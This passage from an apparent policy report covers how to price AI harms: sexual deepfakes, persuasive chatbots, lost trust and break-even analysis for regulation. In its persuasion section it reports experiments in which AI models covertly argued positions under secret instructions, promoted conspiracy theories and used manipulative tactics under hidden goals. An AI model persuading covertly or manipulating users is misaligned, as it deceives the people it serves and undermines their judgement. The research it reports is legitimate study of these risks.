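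Evidence about the psychological effects of sexual deepfakes comes mostly from studies of real intimate images shared without consent. *Nonconsensual Pornography Among U.S. Adults* (Ruvalcaba and Eaton, 2020) surveyed 3,044 people, of whom about one in 12 had been victims. Female victims reported worse psychological wellbeing and more physical symptoms than other women. *Revenge Porn and Mental Health* (Bates, 2017) drew on interviews with 18 female survivors, who described anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't prove that the images caused the difference, and the interview sample was too small and self-selected to show how common these reactions are. A fake may also hurt less than a real image that a former partner leaked, or more if strangers believe it. Nobody seems to have followed a large group of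 deepfake victims from before the image appeared to long afterwards.

### An estimate per person depicted

A QALY estimate therefore needs many assumptions. The shares and durations below are invented. The health weights are the ones assumed earlier for moderate anxiety and depression, and the price is £85,900 per QALY.

| What happens to the person depicted | Share | Loss for each such person | Contribution to the average |
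|---|---|---|---|
| Never finds out | 50% | £0 | £0 |
| Feels humiliated for three months but has no health problem | 20% | £0 in QALYs | £0 |
| Is moderately anxious for six months | 20% | 0.1 × 0.5 × £85,900 = £4,295 | £859 |
| Is depressed for two years | 10% | 0.3 × 2 × £85,900 = £51,540 | £5,154 |
| Average | | | £6,013 |

The second row shows why QALYs aren't enough. If humiliation lowers life satisfaction by one point for those three months, the WELLBY loss is

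*1 × 0.25 × £15,920 = £3,980*

per humiliated person, which adds £796 to the average. Adding it does not double-count anything, because these people have no QALY loss. The total is about £6,800 per person depicted. It depends mostly on the last row of the table. If 20% became depressed instead of 10%, with fewer people never finding out, the total would be about £12,000.

Both units measure wellbeing as people feel it, so they record zero harm to people who never find out that a deepfake of them exists. Many would still say that the user who made it wronged them, and an employer or a date may have seen the picture.

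To apply such a figure to Grok, an analyst would have to guess how many images there were of each person. Conger and colleagues mention that Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak, or about 11 each. If Grok's images followed the same pattern, the 1.8 million would depict about 160,000 women. This estimate is rough because the forum's videos may have concentrated on fewer people. At £6,800 per woman, a user would have to value each image at about £600 for the benefits to match the harm. Many of the pictures showed swimwear, so the average harm may have been much lower. Even at £100 per woman, a user would have to value each image, which Grok provided for free, at about £9.

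### What the law would pay

The sums in US legislation are much larger. The DEFIANCE Act would let people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly made or shared one, or requested and received one, without their consent. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), they could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They could instead claim their actual damages, including the defendant's profits. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

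The DEFIANCE Act is not law. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but in November CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) described it as stalled in the House. If the House doesn't vote before Congress adjourns, supporters will have to start again, according to the campaign page Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* A separate bill, the NO FAKES Act, cleared a Senate committee in June. It covers unauthorised AI copies of anyone's voice or likeness and would make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work (Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026)).

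Some states have already set their own dollar amounts by law. In California, a victim can choose statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Minnesota allows a penalty of up to $100,000, payable to the victim, on top of damages for mental anguish.

At $1.30 to the pound, the estimate of £6,800 is about $8,800, so the DEFIANCE Act's basic sum is 17 times as large. Part of the gap arises because the estimate is an average that includes victims who would not sue. Only people who have found out about the deepfake can sue, and leaving out everyone else doubles the estimate to about $17,700. Those who do sue will also tend to be the worst affected, and the harm from a two-year depression alone is valued at about $67,000.

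The rest of the gap has more to do with deterrence. By the earlier formula for statutory damages, $150,000 per successful claim matches an average harm of $8,800 if one in 17 of the people depicted wins. The true rate is probably far lower, because many makers are anonymous and, as Shultz and colleagues point out, most of the material is on small sites that are often offshore. If one in 1,000 wins, makers pay an average of $150 per person depicted. An award of $150,000 could then far exceed the average harm and still be far too low to deter makers.

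The two figures therefore have different uses. A company or regulator deciding whether a filter is worth its cost needs the average harm to everyone the filter would protect, while a court needs a sum that one victim can claim without having to prove, in humiliating detail, how much the picture hurt. Multiplying $150,000 by 160,000 women would give $24 billion, but that total is not an estimate of the harm Grok did or of what its users are likely to pay.

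### People who stay out of sight

Many more people fear deepfakes than are targeted by them. In 2025, the Children's Commissioner for England reported that girls were keeping pictures of themselves off the internet in case someone used an undressing app on them. The girls compared this precaution to not walking home alone at night. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) describes a "silencing effect" that discourages women from taking part in democracy.

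Fear-days suit this group because an analyst can count frightened people without having to show that anyone made a picture of them. Suppose that, because of an episode like Grok's, 5 million women each spend two extra days afraid, and that avoiding a day of fear is worth £25 to them:

*5,000,000 × 2 × £25 = £250 million*

Harm valued at £6,800 per depicted person would reach the same total at about 37,000 people. These figures are invented, but they show how widespread fear can outweigh severe harm.

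Counting fear-days understates the harm to people who protect themselves. A woman who deletes her photos and drops her plan to stand for the local council may stop worrying about deepfakes after two days, while another who carries on as before may worry for thirty. The second woman has 15 times as many fear-days, even though the first gave up her chance to hold office. An analyst would have to value that loss separately, perhaps by asking how much the first woman would need to be paid to give up her plan if there were no deepfakes. That estimate would still exclude the loss to voters, who have one fewer candidate to choose from.

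### Disbelieving the genuine recording

The harm to people who rely on recordings is the hardest to measure, though researchers have tested parts of it experimentally. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, described real political scandals to more than 15,000 Americans and varied how the politician responded. Politicians who falsely called a story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. This tactic worked when people read about the scandal but largely failed when they saw it on video. The false claims didn't reduce general trust in the media.

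That is better news than many accounts of deepfakes suggest, although the data predate the latest video generators. Warnings about deepfakes may do more damage. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think that genuine videos were fake, but no better at spotting fakes.

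Some loss of trust is also just good sense. Suppose everyone shown in a fake video denies it, and half of the people shown in genuine ones deny it too. Then

*chance that a denied video is fake = f / (f + 0.5 × (1 − f))*

where *f* is the share of such videos that are fake. If *f* is 1%, a denial should leave a viewer 2% sure that the video is fake. If *f* rises to 10%, the figure is 18%. The liar gains even though the viewer has reasoned perfectly, so an analyst can't treat every doubt as a mistake that better education would fix. The harm comes from the fakes that made the doubt reasonable.

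If deepfakes make a news organisation spend 20 extra minutes verifying each of 100,000 clips a year, at £30 an hour, the extra checking costs it £1 million a year. Courts also pay forensic experts, and banks pay staff to call customers back. These costs are economic losses, and they give a lower bound on the total harm. To estimate more of the harm, an analyst could use contingent valuation to ask households what they would pay for cameras that sign each recording so that anyone can verify it. But respondents would have to guess how often they would otherwise be fooled, and by what. No method can put a credible price on a corrupt minister staying in office because people disbelieved a genuine video, since nobody can say what would have happened if they had believed it.

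### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers apps designed to produce such material, as well as any system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" (legal text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). People who deliberately use a system to make such material also break the law.

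Legislators justified the ban by citing the threat to dignity, autonomy and private life. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the material as "sexual violence and abuse". The test does not require measuring users' enjoyment of an app or weighing it against the harm.

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described this choice in 1972. Under a liability rule, someone may take a thing and pay a price that a court sets afterwards. Under a property rule, they must first get the consent of the owner, who can name a price or refuse any offer. Damages for deepfakes work like a liability rule, and the EU's consent requirement works more like a property rule. The consent requirement protects people who say that no sum would be enough, because they can refuse. The rule for images of children is stricter still, because consent makes no difference.

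The ban still requires some balancing. Officials have to decide which safeguards are "reasonable" for a given system, which means weighing the cost of a filter against the abuse it prevents. Legislators also had to define the prohibited material, and their definition excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok made would therefore probably be legal under the ban, although CCDH counted them and the women in them objected.

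Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, limits that aren't based on any estimate of harm. But nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Together, the ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million from the EU. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, adds that outsiders can't verify the sites' safeguards. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. It doesn't need to put a monetary value on humiliation to ban an app, but because its staff is limited, it needs some idea of which apps do the most harm.

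## Persuasive systems and the loss of trust

Someone whom a chatbot has misled usually has no complaint, unlike a woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself and knows that someone has wronged her. It is also hard to estimate how much harm persuasive AI systems do, because systems that persuade people easily in experiments may hardly persuade them at all in ordinary use.

### How far a conversation moves people

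*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 AI models. The researchers told each model to change the person's mind on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved people's agreement by roughly 9 points on average on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. For one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

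The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts or apparent facts. Models told to rely on information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to persuade, and extra training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear about AI, added less than one point.

Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but instructing one version of GPT-4o to use information lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's opinions by about 16 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims may be a by-product of making models persuasive, since instructing a model to invent evidence made it less accurate but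 no more persuasive.

Views about candidates are harder to shift. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support moved by 2 to 3 points out of 100 and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. They put the effect of ordinary political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

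A changed opinion may have no consequences, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did. Their 14,779 UK participants could sign a real petition, and some could also donate part of a bonus to the group behind it. In two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, and in the first it raised the average donation by 8p. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, the one that relied on information changed opinions most and increased signatures least. An analyst therefore can't infer a system's effect on behavior from its effect on stated opinions.

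All these participants had agreed to a conversation on a subject that the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built an AI assistant, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some got a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used the ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

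Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21. The hidden version raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. When it did raise the subject, its passing remarks changed few minds.

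A survey experiment measures one part of the formula for valuing a harm, the effect on people who have had a persuasive conversation, but not how many people would have one. An analyst who applied the 21 points to every user of this assistant would have overstated the effect about twentyfold. The 1-point figure is uncertain (its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7) and comes from a single topic. Velez and colleagues also told their assistant to be discreet, and a model that a company trained specifically for persuasion might have a larger effect.

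### Persuasion that helps

Changing someone's mind is not a harm in itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much of AI's influence as benign or beneficial, and warns that attempts to reduce manipulation could make systems less useful, for instance in education. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

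AI can also strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects. An analyst who counted every change of mind as a harm would therefore assign almost the same harm to debunking conspiracy theories as to promoting them.

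With a simple safeguard, an instruction to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o still lowered belief in the theories by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6. GPT-5.2, a later model, mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to raise belief in them, so belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore remove much of the harm and keep the benefit, which is better than withdrawing the system.

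### A satisfied victim

Willingness to pay, contingent valuation and life satisfaction all use a person's own preferences or feelings to measure harm. This works for air pollution, because breathing dirty air doesn't make people want more of it. But a persuasive system can change those preferences and feelings before the analyst measures them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone pays £10 a month for a chatbot and is unsure whether the trails behind aircraft contain mind-altering chemicals. Over several conversations, the chatbot convinces them that the trails do. The user thinks the chatbot has told them something important and would now pay £12 a month to keep it. They still rate their life satisfaction at 7.5.

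Measured by willingness to pay, the chatbot's benefit has risen by £2 a month, or £24 million a year for a million such users. Their life satisfaction has not changed. If a survey asked them to vote on a tax to stop chatbots spreading the theory, they would reject it at any price because they would see the programme as censorship. They have no illness to include in a QALY calculation and no reason to sue.

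Suppose instead that the chatbot had talked the user out of the theory, and the user found this mildly annoying and would pay only £9. WTP would then be higher for the chatbot that misled its user than for the one that told the truth. The experiments suggest this could happen. In the first one by Costello and colleagues, people the AI had argued towards a conspiracy theory rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, while people it had argued away from one rated them 3.84. The first group also found the AI more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose slightly more.

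Hidden persuasion can also put people off. Velez and colleagues found that users of the secretly instructed assistant trusted it as much as other users did, but were slightly more likely to feel it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. WTP would show a small loss, but that loss would reflect the users' irritation, so a more skilful persuader would appear less harmful because it irritated them less.

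### Whose judgement to use instead

An analyst could rely on the preferences people had before they used the system. In the example, the user might have said beforehand that they would pay £20 to avoid being talked into something false. But earlier preferences may rest on earlier mistakes. A firm believer in a conspiracy theory would have paid to avoid the conversation that corrected them, so this standard would count the correction as a harm. It helps a little to ask about the kind of influence rather than the subject, because people can say what they would pay for an assistant that never uses false claims to change their minds without knowing which of their own beliefs are wrong.

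Another option is to use informed preferences, or what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and how the system had influenced them. Posner and Sunstein propose a version of this in their rule that regulators should ignore willingness to pay based on a factual mistake. Researchers can approximate informed preferences by telling people what happened and asking them again. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues told the misled participants that the AI had deceived them, then used a second AI conversation to rebut the false claims from the first. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level.

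But the correction was also persuasion by an AI, and whoever speaks last has an advantage. Belief in the theories ended lower than it started, which was probably an improvement, since fact-checking rated 91% of them false. Views on universal basic income can't be checked this way, and a person who has heard the best case on each side could reasonably end up with any view. Minimal disclosure may also fail to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved views on policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Labeling the author as an AI made no significant difference, although 95% of those who saw the label believed it.

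The remaining option is to have someone else judge whether the persuasion was harmful. The judge could check whether the claims were true, but GPT-4o made some people's beliefs less accurate even when told to use accurate arguments, because it could select true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. The judge could instead look at the methods of persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, hold that manipulation harms people by bypassing their reasoning, even if it fails to change their minds. They measured how often eight warning signs, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, appeared in conversations about public policy with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. At least one sign appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. However, the frequency of these signs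 didn't reliably predict how many people changed their minds, so an analyst can't use it to estimate the size of the effect.

People could also abuse an outside judge's power. A government, for example, could decide that support for its opponents' policies is a harmful belief. And ruling that a belief is false doesn't put a price on the harm. Ruan would judge a system by what it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, including their ability to make their own choices, but deliberately offers no formula for doing so.

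It seems best to use different methods for factual and political questions. Where the facts can be checked, an analyst can use informed preferences. On political questions without a right answer, the analyst should judge only the means of persuasion, such as secrecy or false claims, and not the direction in which opinions shifted.

### The value of trusting other people

Persuasive systems might also do a more diffuse harm. In the opinion piece *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon thinks AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results soon but worries that it will steadily erode trust in institutions. Economists developed a method for valuing trust long before chatbots existed.

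They begin with surveys that ask people about their life satisfaction, their income and whether they trust others. Some ask how likely a stranger would be to return a lost wallet. Helliwell and Wang, in *Trust and well-being*, point out that because satisfaction is linked to both income and trust, an analyst can calculate how much extra income would go with the same rise in satisfaction as a given rise in trust. In a common form, the statistical model is

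*life satisfaction = a + b × ln(income) + c × trust + other factors*

A change in trust, *ΔT*, then corresponds to the same change in satisfaction as raising income from *M* to

*M × e^(c × ΔT / b)*

Published estimates of the value of trust are very large. *New Evidence on Trust and Well-being* estimates that social trust (trust in other people generally) is probably worth at least as much as a doubling of household income. Trust in the police, the courts, parliament and politicians adds further value. In *Well-being and Trust in the Workplace*, Helliwell and Huang (2008) found that raising trust in management by a tenth of the scale is equivalent to raising income by over 30%. If that relationship held along the whole scale, moving from the bottom to the top would be equivalent to multiplying income by nearly 14 (1.3^10 ≈ 13.8), which is hard to believe.

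One reason for such figures is that *b* is in the denominator. Suppose that people who trust others are 0.35 points more satisfied, and that the survey estimate of *b* is 0.5. Trust is then worth as much as multiplying someone's income by e^(0.35/0.5), or about 2. With the UK Treasury's value of 1.96, the multiplier is only about 1.2. For someone earning £30,673, trust is worth about £31,000 a year in the first calculation and £6,000 in the second, even though the link between trust and satisfaction is identical. A survey that understates the effect of income therefore exaggerates the value of trust. Using the Treasury's WELLBY price avoids this problem and gives £4,550 in the same prices.

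It is also unclear how much of the link between trust and satisfaction is causal. Satisfied people may judge strangers more kindly, and living in a safe neighbourhood can make someone both happier and more trusting. Helliwell and Huang consider their workplace values too large to reflect a full equilibrium, in which workers would already have moved to employers they trusted. They suggest that managers and workers have overlooked opportunities to improve their workplaces, but part of the gap could equally arise because trust causes less of the satisfaction than the model implies.

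Even a correct causal estimate of how trust affects well-being might not apply to trust lost through AI. People in high-trust places usually live among trustworthy people, and much of the benefit may come from their neighbours' honesty rather than from trust itself. Someone whom a chatbot makes suspicious of honest neighbours still benefits from that honesty, for example when a neighbour returns a lost wallet. If the chatbot correctly warns someone about a dishonest official, the loss of trust may be good for them. An average can also understate the loss to people facing misfortunes such as illness and unemployment, since *New Evidence on Trust and Well-being* reports that living in a high-trust environment makes people more resilient to them.

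*Why Social Capital Matters for Economic Output and Welfare* suggests basing a price on productivity, the cost of searching for jobs, or the time and money people spend building networks, rather than on life satisfaction. These measures fit economic theory better, but a person's unease about whom to believe would barely affect them.

### From one chatbot to a national loss of trust

To count a loss of trust as a harm caused by a particular system, an analyst would need evidence for every step between the system's outputs and people's satisfaction with their lives.

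| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The system produces misleading or manipulative content | Measured in experiments |
| People encounter it in ordinary use | Measured for one political topic |
| It changes what they believe | Measured |
| The change lasts | Measured for about a month |
| The new belief makes them trust people or institutions less | Not measured |
| Enough people change to lower trust nationally | Not measured |
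| Lower trust makes people less satisfied with life | Measured as a correlation |

The fifth step is plausible, because most conspiracy theories accuse powerful people of acting in secret. In exploratory analyses, Costello and colleagues found that talking someone into one theory also raised their belief in others the conversation had not covered. But the only trust they measured was in AI, and it went up.

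National surveys show no clear fall in trust so far. According to ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026), 65.3% of adults in Great Britain said in June 2026 that they trusted most people, and about a quarter trusted the UK government. Both figures were much the same a year earlier. However, 78% of people were concerned about the spread of misinformation when they thought about future elections.

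Stable averages don't rule out a large harm. If trusting most people is worth 0.35 points of life satisfaction, as assumed above, then a fall of one percentage point among 55 million adults would cost

*550,000 × 0.35 × £15,920 ≈ £3.1 billion a year*

A survey of 4,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points on a share like this, so it could easily miss such a fall. If it did detect one, nobody could tell how much was due to chatbots rather than scandals, social media or food prices.

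### What an analyst could price now

Money lost through manipulation is the easiest part to price, though it is an economic loss. Akbulut and colleagues came close to measuring it. In their financial task, people who had talked with the AI were more likely to stake a small bonus on an investment strategy than people who had read one-sided information cards. Because the investments were fictitious, the experiment measured willingness to take a risk, not losses. Even with real money, an analyst would have to decide what counts as a loss. If a charity's chatbot persuaded 10 million people to give an extra 8p each, it would raise £800,000, and many of the donors might be glad they gave.

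Lost time can also be valued in money. If an hour is worth £10, someone loses £1.50 in a nine-minute conversation that they would have refused had they known its purpose.

Researchers could estimate the monetary value of regret by telling people how a system had influenced them and then asking what they would have paid to avoid it. Costello and colleagues told misled participants what had happened, so a similar experiment would need only one more question. The answers would partly depend on how the researchers worded the disclosure, but they would still be better evidence than users' willingness to pay while they were satisfied and unaware of the influence.

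Damage to elections has no comparable price. Velez and colleagues note that even small effects could matter in a close vote. If a tenth of voters used a chatbot that moved 1% of them from no to yes, the yes vote would rise by 0.1 percentage points. That usually wouldn't affect the outcome, but occasionally it would change the government. The winners would then be willing to pay to keep the result, and the losers to reverse it. Adding up those sums wouldn't measure the harm from the manipulation, because the total would depend on which side was richer or cared more.

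Many people would object to secret interference even if it had not changed the result, and damage to public debate may produce no identifiable result. A contingent valuation survey could estimate how much households would pay for independent chatbot audits, which Velez and colleagues think could detect hidden political instructions. But respondents would have to guess how much manipulation the audits would prevent.

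## Deciding when some harms have no agreed price

A regulator who has to decide about chatbot audits this year can't wait for a credible price on damage to public debate. Break-even analysis offers a way to decide without one. It means working out how much harm a measure must prevent for its benefits to equal its costs:

*required reduction = cost of the measure / total priced harm*

If a rule costs £10 million a year and targets harm valued at £200 million a year, it breaks even by preventing 5% of that harm. Officials then have to judge only whether the rule could plausibly prevent at least 5%, not predict how well it will work.

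### The Online Safety Act's 1.3%

UK officials used this method for the Online Safety Act. *The Online Safety Act* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimates the Act's cost at £2.97 billion over ten years, mostly for extra content moderation, and values seven kinds of online harm at about £254 billion.

| Harm | Cost over ten years | How officials priced it |
|---|---|---|
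| Cyberstalking | £218 billion | 807,000 victims a year at £30,800 each |
| Fraud | £18.9 billion | 1.6 million cases a year at the average cost of a fraud |
| Child sexual abuse involving contact | £7.6 billion | The 19% of the national cost that police data link to the internet |
| Cyberbullying | £5.9 billion | 911,587 children a year at about £670 each |
| Drug sales | £3.9 billion | About 2% of the cost of organised drug supply |
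| Modern slavery | £0.3 billion | 90 cases a year at about £0.3 million each |
| Hate crime | £0.1 billion | 1,728 offences a year at £6,270 or £14,800 each |

Dividing £2.97 billion by £254 billion gives 1.17%. Officials assumed that the Act would not reduce harm until its second year, which raises the break-even point to 1.3%.

They also reported that benefits would be 2.3 times costs if the Act cut harm by 3%, and 3.8 times costs if it cut harm by 5%. These ratios add no new evidence, because they follow from the break-even point:

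*3 / 1.3 = 2.3*

*5 / 1.3 = 3.8*

The 3% and 5% are illustrative assumptions. If the Act cut harm by only 1%, the ratio would be 0.8 and the Act would cost more than it was worth.

Cyberstalking makes up 86% of the priced harm. Officials counted as a victim anyone who told the national crime survey that someone had sent them more than one obscene or threatening message, or had repeatedly posted such material about them. They assigned each victim the full cost of a stalking offence, citing a stalking charity's work as evidence that online stalking does as much psychological damage as stalking in person. Emotional harm accounts for about three-quarters of that cost, so distress from cyberstalking makes up roughly £160 billion of the £254 billion. If the average cost per victim were a tenth as high, the Act would have to prevent between 5% and 6% of the priced harm. If cyberstalking were left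 out, it would have to prevent about 9%.

For cyberbullying, officials used QALYs and the Home Office's formula. They assumed that 37% of bullied children become depressed for two months:

*0.37 × 0.145 × 0.167 × £71,385 ≈ £640*

The other 63% add nothing to this figure, however humiliated they were.

Officials could not price the Act's effect on terrorism, controlling behaviour by partners, threats of violence or children's exposure to pornography. Intimate image abuse is not priced separately, although the Act created new offences for it. The department calls its approach "very conservative" because counting more harms would lower the percentage required to break even. But the priced total also includes harm that the Act can't prevent, because police flag an offence as online if any part of it involved the internet, even if it would have happened anyway. This overcounting lowers the required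 percentage, and it is unclear whether it outweighs the effect of the omitted harms.

The break-even point fell while officials were working on the law. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *The Online Safety Bill* (2021) gave 3.9% for the government's preferred version and 3.1% for a narrower one. The same department's *The Online Safety Bill* (2022) gave 2.1%. Dividing the benefit needed each year by the break-even point gives the amount of priced harm used in each assessment.

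| Assessment | Benefit needed per year | Priced harm per year | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft, preferred version | £253 million | £6.5 billion | 3.9% |
| 2022 | £278 million | £13 billion | 2.1% |
| 2024, on enactment | £345 million | £27 billion | 1.3% |

The UK government's *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024) states that, to break even, the Act "must prevent just 1.3% of online harms", but this figure covers only the seven harms that officials had priced. The break-even point fell by two-thirds, even though the law became more expensive, because the estimate of harm quadrupled.

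The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent watchdog, reviewed the assessment in *The Online Safety Act 2023* (2024). It accepted break-even analysis as reasonable but asked the department to explain the jump in cyberstalking. It noted that most of the priced harm was already criminal and asked why existing laws and enforcement had not worked. It also pointed to the department's admission that there was little evidence the benefits would reach the level needed. The committee rated the assessment "fit for purpose", but that rating covers only the estimate of business costs and the treatment of small firms.

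Distress caused by legal content is among the hardest harms to price, so it contributed almost nothing to the numerical case for regulating that content in the Online Safety Bill. In 2022 the bill still covered content that was legal but harmful to adults, though Parliament later removed those duties. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Online Safety Bill* (2022) noted that the two priced harms of this kind, cyberbullying and intimidation of public figures, made up only about 0.5% of the total priced harm. In the 2021 draft, covering such content added about £50 million a year to the cost. On these figures, which come from different years, doing so would have had to eliminate well over half of that 0.5% to pay for itself.

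### Solving for the price instead

Officials can also turn the calculation around by assuming how well a measure works and solving for the price at which it pays. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot makes 200,000 of its 10 million users lonelier each year, and that a safeguard costing £20 million a year would prevent a quarter of these cases:

*price at which it pays = cost / (people affected × share of cases prevented)*

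*£20,000,000 / (200,000 × 0.25) = £400*

At £15,920 per WELLBY, £400 is the value of a tenth of a point of life satisfaction for three months. An official who thinks the average affected user loses more than that should favour the safeguard, and doesn't need to decide whether the loss is worth £500 or £5,000.

| Share of cases prevented | Price at which the safeguard pays | Equivalent loss of life satisfaction |
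|---|---|---|
| 50% | £200 | 0.1 points for about six and a half weeks |
| 25% | £400 | 0.1 points for three months |
| 5% | £2,000 | 0.5 points for three months |
| 1% | £10,000 | 0.6 points for a year |

The price put on the harm matters much less if the developer can first test how well the safeguard works. A trial that narrowed the estimated share of harm the safeguard prevents from 1–50% to about 25% would help this decision more than another survey of what people would pay to avoid loneliness.

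Break-even analysis can mislead officials who are choosing how strict a safeguard should be. Suppose one safeguard costs £20 million and helps 50,000 people, while a stricter one costs £40 million and helps 60,000. The stricter one breaks even if helping each person is worth £667 on average, which may look acceptable. But its extra £20 million helps only 10,000 more people, at £2,000 each. Officials should therefore compare the extra cost with the extra number of people helped.

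### Half a price or none

The US car safety regulator, NHTSA, faced a version of this problem when it proposed a rule that would in practice put a rear-view camera in every new car. The aim was to stop drivers from reversing over people they couldn't see. Children under five made up 44% of those killed, and the driver was often a parent. The regulator estimated that the rule would cost $11.8 million or $19.7 million per life saved, depending on how heavily it discounted future benefits, while it valued preventing a death at $6.1 million. It listed four benefits that it said "cannot be monetized":

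- Children have more years of life ahead of them.
- People may value protecting a child more than protecting an adult.
- Killing one's own child is a distinct kind of horror.
- The rule would serve equity, which the regulator did not explain.

The regulator tentatively concluded that these benefits justified the cost. It issued the rule in 2014, and cameras became compulsory in new cars in 2018.

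While the rule was still pending, the legal scholar Arden Rowell (2012), in *Partial Valuation in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, objected to the regulator's reasoning. Leaving the parents' horror out of the sum implies that people would pay nothing to prevent it, which is plainly false. Rowell recommends partial valuation, or counting whatever people would pay even if money can't express everything they care about. Someone might pay $5 to wake up to birdsong without believing the two are the same.

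The regulator had itself cited a study in which people would pay $12–15 million to prevent a child's death and $6–10 million to prevent an adult's. Valuing the young children at $15 million and everyone else at $6.1 million gives an average of about $10 million per life saved. The remaining benefits would then have to be worth only $1.8 million per life saved for the rule to break even at the lower cost estimate. If none of the benefits were valued first, all four together would have to be worth $5.7 million per life saved.

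Rowell also holds that a benefit nobody would pay for can't make a rule pass a monetary test it otherwise fails, though the benefit may matter to a decision made on other grounds. In a reply that Rowell summarises, Melissa Luttrell points out that no presidential order makes the monetary test decisive. Luttrell adds that new research into these prices would often delay protection for longer than the resulting numbers would justify. That is a serious objection for AI products, which change faster than most studies can be completed.

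The opposite worry is that a partial estimate leads officials to neglect whatever it omits. Silverman (2025), in *The Biden Administration's Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*, argues that when officials treat priced effects as facts and unpriced ones as values, they give the unpriced effects too little weight, whatever they promise. Silverman also denies that people have a fixed price for analysts to discover. A person might pay very little as a customer to keep an app free of deepfakes, yet vote as a citizen to ban them. Silverman would let democratic institutions set the goals and limit economists to finding the cheapest way to reach them.

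Rowell seems right about the arithmetic and Silverman about how people read the result. For example, readers can't tell from the announcement that the Online Safety Act need prevent "just 1.3% of online harms" that the sum left out children's exposure to pornography. An analyst can make such misreading less likely by reporting how much the unpriced effects must be worth to change the decision, such as the $1.8 million per life for the cameras. Silverman's own proposal still needs such figures, because a legislature that wants chatbots to cause less loneliness has to decide how much less, and at what cost.

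### US agencies price fewer benefits

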